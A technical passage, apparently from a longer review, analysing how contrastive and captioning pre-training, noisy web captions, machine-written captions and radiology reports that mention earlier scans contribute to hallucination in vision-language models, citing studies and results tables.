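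$$\frac{p_{\text{noisy}}(t\mid x)}{p(t)} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}+\varepsilon$$

If a fifth of the texts are random, a ratio of 50 falls to 40.2 and a ratio of 0 rises to 0.2. The order of the texts stays the same, so the contrastive model still ranks the right one first. But a captioning model that samples its output writes a random text a fifth of the time, at least until fine-tuning on better captions corrects this.

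The noise does bring low contrastive ratios closer together. Take an unlikely text with a ratio of 0.5 and a clearly false one with a ratio of 0.01. Without noise, the first ratio is 50 times the second. With noise, the ratios become 0.6 and 0.208, so the first is only about three times the second. A real model only approximates these ratios, so it will confuse the two texts more often.

Text that mentions things missing from the image does more damage when it is related to the image than when it is random. For example, the owner of a photograph of an empty beach might write that they walk their dog there. If 5% of the texts for empty beaches mention a dog, compared with 2% of all texts, the best captioning model gives a 5% probability to a dog being mentioned for an empty beach. Nothing in the picture indicates which owners will mention one, so the decoder can only lower its loss by guessing.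 The contrastive score depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 2.5, so it also treats the mention of a dog as mild evidence that the text matches the image.

Contrastive and captioning models both learn the false association, but a contrastive model can store it in the text encoder, which LVLM developers discard. Its training doesn't require the vision encoder to represent a dog that isn't in the picture. A captioning model stores the association in its decoder, which generates the text. If developers discard the decoder too and keep only the vision encoder, this difference between the objectives mostly disappears.

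A phrase that is equally common with every image affects only the captioning model. If 10% of all texts credit the photographer, whatever the picture shows, the credit is as likely given any particular image as it is overall. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so the phrase adds nothing to the contrastive score, but the captioning decoder still learns to write it in 10% of its captions.

### Machine-written captions

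One way to avoid noisy web text is to have a vision-language model write new captions. To test whether this helps, Li and colleagues trained OpenVision on the original web captions only. Scores dropped on most of their benchmarks, about as much as when they removed the captioning decoder.

Liu and colleagues found the same with OpenVision 2, which is trained with captioning alone. Machine-written captions raised its POPE score by more than four points and its score on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, from 58.6 to 67.9. Its score on science questions fell slightly, from 75.3 to 74.5. Web text sometimes contains knowledge that no one could get from the picture, which makes it a bad example of how to describe an image but useful for other tasks.

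Contrastive training also benefits from machine-written captions. *SynthCLIP* (2024) reports that a CLIP model trained on CC3M's images did clearly better on several benchmarks with captions from LLaVA than with the original texts. In *ALIP* (2023), machine-written captions led to similar or better image classification on every dataset except one of cars, perhaps because web text names the make and model while a short generated caption just mentions a car. Neither result concerns hallucination.

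Contrastive and captioning objectives use long captions differently. *CLIPS* (2024), the method behind OpenVision, found that contrastive training generally worked best with about 32 tokens of text, or one or two sentences. It therefore takes one random sentence from each machine-written caption and uses it alongside the web text. The captioning loss trains the decoder to predict the full machine-written caption. If the fourth of five sentences mentions a microwave that isn't in the image, that sentence is used in only a fifth of the contrastive comparisons for that image, but the captioning loss trains on it every time.

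### Errors that machine-written captions pass on

Such inventions are common. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, had GPT-4o split captions into visual details and judge each one. They checked 1,000 captions from each of two existing datasets, and 1,000 that their own captioner wrote for the same data:

| Captions | Average length | Details per caption | Wrong details (%) | Captions with no wrong detail (%) |
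|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapFusion | 23.5 | 2.6 | 14.0 | 72.3 |
| Their captioner, same data | 80.4 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 73.9 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 49.4 | 7.0 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| Their captioner, same data | 72.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 73.3 |

In Recap-DataComp-1B, which OpenVision was trained on, a quarter of the details were wrong, and 70% of the captions contained at least one error. The share of captions with an error is only slightly higher in CapFusion than among the new captions, but CapFusion's captions mention far fewer details, and each detail is almost three times as likely to be wrong as one in the new captions.

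Zhang and colleagues built their captioner by first fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-7B on captions that GPT-4o wrote and people corrected. The model then wrote eight captions for each image, and a critic made from two much larger models picked the best and the worst. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the captioner to make the best caption more probable and the worst less probable, relative to a fixed copy of itself. They matched the average lengths of the best and worst captions so that the model wouldn't just learn to write shorter ones. On a held-out test set, the share of captions without errors rose from 48.3% to 77.9%.

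They then pre-trained an LVLM on 20 million image-text pairs from each source and measured how many of its own descriptions contained no wrong detail:

| Pre-training text | After pre-training (%) | After light instruction tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 68.4 | 39.3 |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before the extra training | 65.1 | 66.2 |
| Their captioner | 73.9 | 71.9 |

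After pre-training, the models were about as reliable as the captions they had learned from. In Recap-DataComp-1B, 29.7% of the captions are clean, and 33.8% of the captions written by the LVLM trained on it were clean. Of the new captions, 77.9% are clean, as were 73.9% of those written by the LVLM trained on them.

The web-text model is the exception. It did well at first but then dropped to 39.3%. It had probably learned to write short texts with little room for error, and instruction tuning made its descriptions longer. If so, accurate, detailed captions protect against hallucination mainly when a model has to write at length.

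The Recap-DataComp-1B model trained on different images than the web-text and new-caption models did, so its captions may not be the only reason for its low score. GPT-4o also wrote the first drafts for the new captioner and then acted as judge, and it may overlook the kinds of error it makes itself. The comparison between web text and the new captions has only the second problem.

These results seem to conflict with OpenVision's, where captions from the same error-filled collection improved POPE scores. This may be partly because OpenVision's developers kept only the vision encoder, while Zhang and colleagues kept the language model that had learned from the wrong details. That can't be the only reason, because Li and colleagues also trained a tiny LVLM, including its language model, on 4 million pairs from this collection, and it scored 72.9 on POPE, compared with 65.0 for another collection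 of the same size. The type of test probably matters too. Detailed captions, even with some errors, give a model practice at recognising objects, which helps with yes/no questions, while the wrong details do most harm when the model writes freely.

### Radiology reports that refer to unseen scans

Radiology reports are an unusually clear example of text containing information that the image lacks. Radiologists often compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier scans, so their reports contain phrases such as "heart size is stable". The new X-ray alone doesn't show whether the heart has changed or whether an earlier scan exists, so if a model receives only that X-ray, any comparison it writes is a hallucination.

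In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) looked for 18 keywords, such as "unchanged" and "previous", in MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of about 227,000 radiology reports with their X-rays. At least one keyword appeared in 76% of the reports. This figure somewhat overstates how many reports refer to an earlier exam, because the keywords also match phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine", which make no comparison.

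Their system picks existing reports or sentences by how well they match the X-ray, instead of generating text. An earlier version, which used CLIP to score the match, still referred to non-existent scans because the texts it chose from did. The contrastive score does little to prevent this. If a phrase such as "compared to the prior radiograph" is about equally common with all X-rays, its ratio is close to 1 and it hardly affects the choice.

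Ramesh and colleagues trained a program to delete these references, which cut the number of keywords in the collection by 68%. With the edited reports, the system's output became slightly more similar to reports that medical experts had edited. The best BERTScore, which measures overall similarity in meaning, rose from 0.229 to 0.235, but this doesn't show how many false references disappeared.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) counted references to earlier scans in the reports of RadTex, a model that writes its own text. They pre-trained RadTex by captioning on MIMIC-CXR, with one decoder predicting each report forwards and another backwards. At first, 43.0% of its reports referred to an earlier scan. After they removed every sentence with such a reference from the training reports and repeated the pre-training,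 the references fell by 99.8%, but a score for naming the right medical findings also fell by 4.0%.

That is the most direct evidence that removing unsupported text before pre-training prevents a hallucination. But Quigley and colleagues used the same search to clean the training data and to count the errors. They describe the cleaning as a search for "prior" and "compar", which would miss "stable" and "unchanged". A sample report from the final model still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance", which implies a comparison. The 99.8% reduction therefore applies only to the phrases they searched for, and the reduction across all comparisons must be smaller.

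### Cleaning the data later

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to correct a model after pre-training. They had GPT-4 remove references to earlier scans from 19,806 reports, then either fine-tuned the model on the edited reports or used DPO to train it to prefer each edited report to the original. These are the results on 1,383 test cases, based on a longer list of keywords:

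| Training after pre-training | Lines per report that refer to an earlier scan | Reports with at least one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.34 | 51.6 |
| Fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0 |
| DPO, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 27.4 |
| DPO, unrelated lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9 |
| DPO, unrelated lines ignored | 0.39 | 25.2 |

Banerjee and colleagues' counts suggest that their fine-tuned model kept producing these hallucinations because its training data still contained many comparisons. They had chosen reports with many comparisons, and GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons. The edited reports still had 23,169 lines with a reference, or 1.17 per report, and the fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 per report. It roughly matched its training data, which the captioning objective rewards. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone can't remove these hallucinations,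 but they tested only partly cleaned data, which didn't help, so the effect of fully cleaned data is still unknown.

DPO worked better with the same imperfect edits because it trains on the difference between two versions of a report. When GPT-4 deleted one reference but missed another, the loss still pushed the model away from the one it deleted.

The half-weight version, which was the strongest, may have harmed accuracy. A radiologist and a trainee reviewed reports on 33 cases and found serious errors in 28 of that version's reports, compared with 21 for the model before DPO and 21 for the version that weighted all lines equally. These differences are uncertain because there were so few cases.

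### Comparing objectives on X-rays

Quigley and colleagues also compared captioning with contrastive pre-training. They froze each vision encoder and trained a simple classifier on top to recognise five conditions in CheXpert, a separate collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks an X-ray with the condition above one without it. RadTex's encoder scored 89.4%, and the encoder from CheXzero, a contrastive model, scored 89.0%. RadTex had pre-trained on COCO before the X-rays. Without COCO, it also scored 89.0%. CheXzero's encoder is more than three times as large, but it comes from an older CLIP lineage and has a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

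Contrastive training may work less well on X-rays than on photographs. Many patients have similar findings, so more of the reports it treats as mismatched are in fact correct for the image. Captioning avoids this problem. Quigley and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for RadTex's results, but they didn't test it separately.

This comparison measured classification rather than generated text, so it can't show which objective leads to fewer invented findings. The closest evidence comes from the reports RadTex generated, where mentions of a condition were more likely to be correct if the condition was common in the training data. This pattern doesn't establish that the language prior is the cause, because rare conditions are also harder to learn and offer more opportunities for false mentions, since fewer patients have them.

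The evidence on specialised domains is limited. All of these radiology models date from 2022 to 2024 and were trained on reports from MIMIC-CXR. Quigley and colleagues suggest that captioning pre-training could also suit satellite and aerial images, because people in that field also need finely detailed written reports, but present no experiment on such images.
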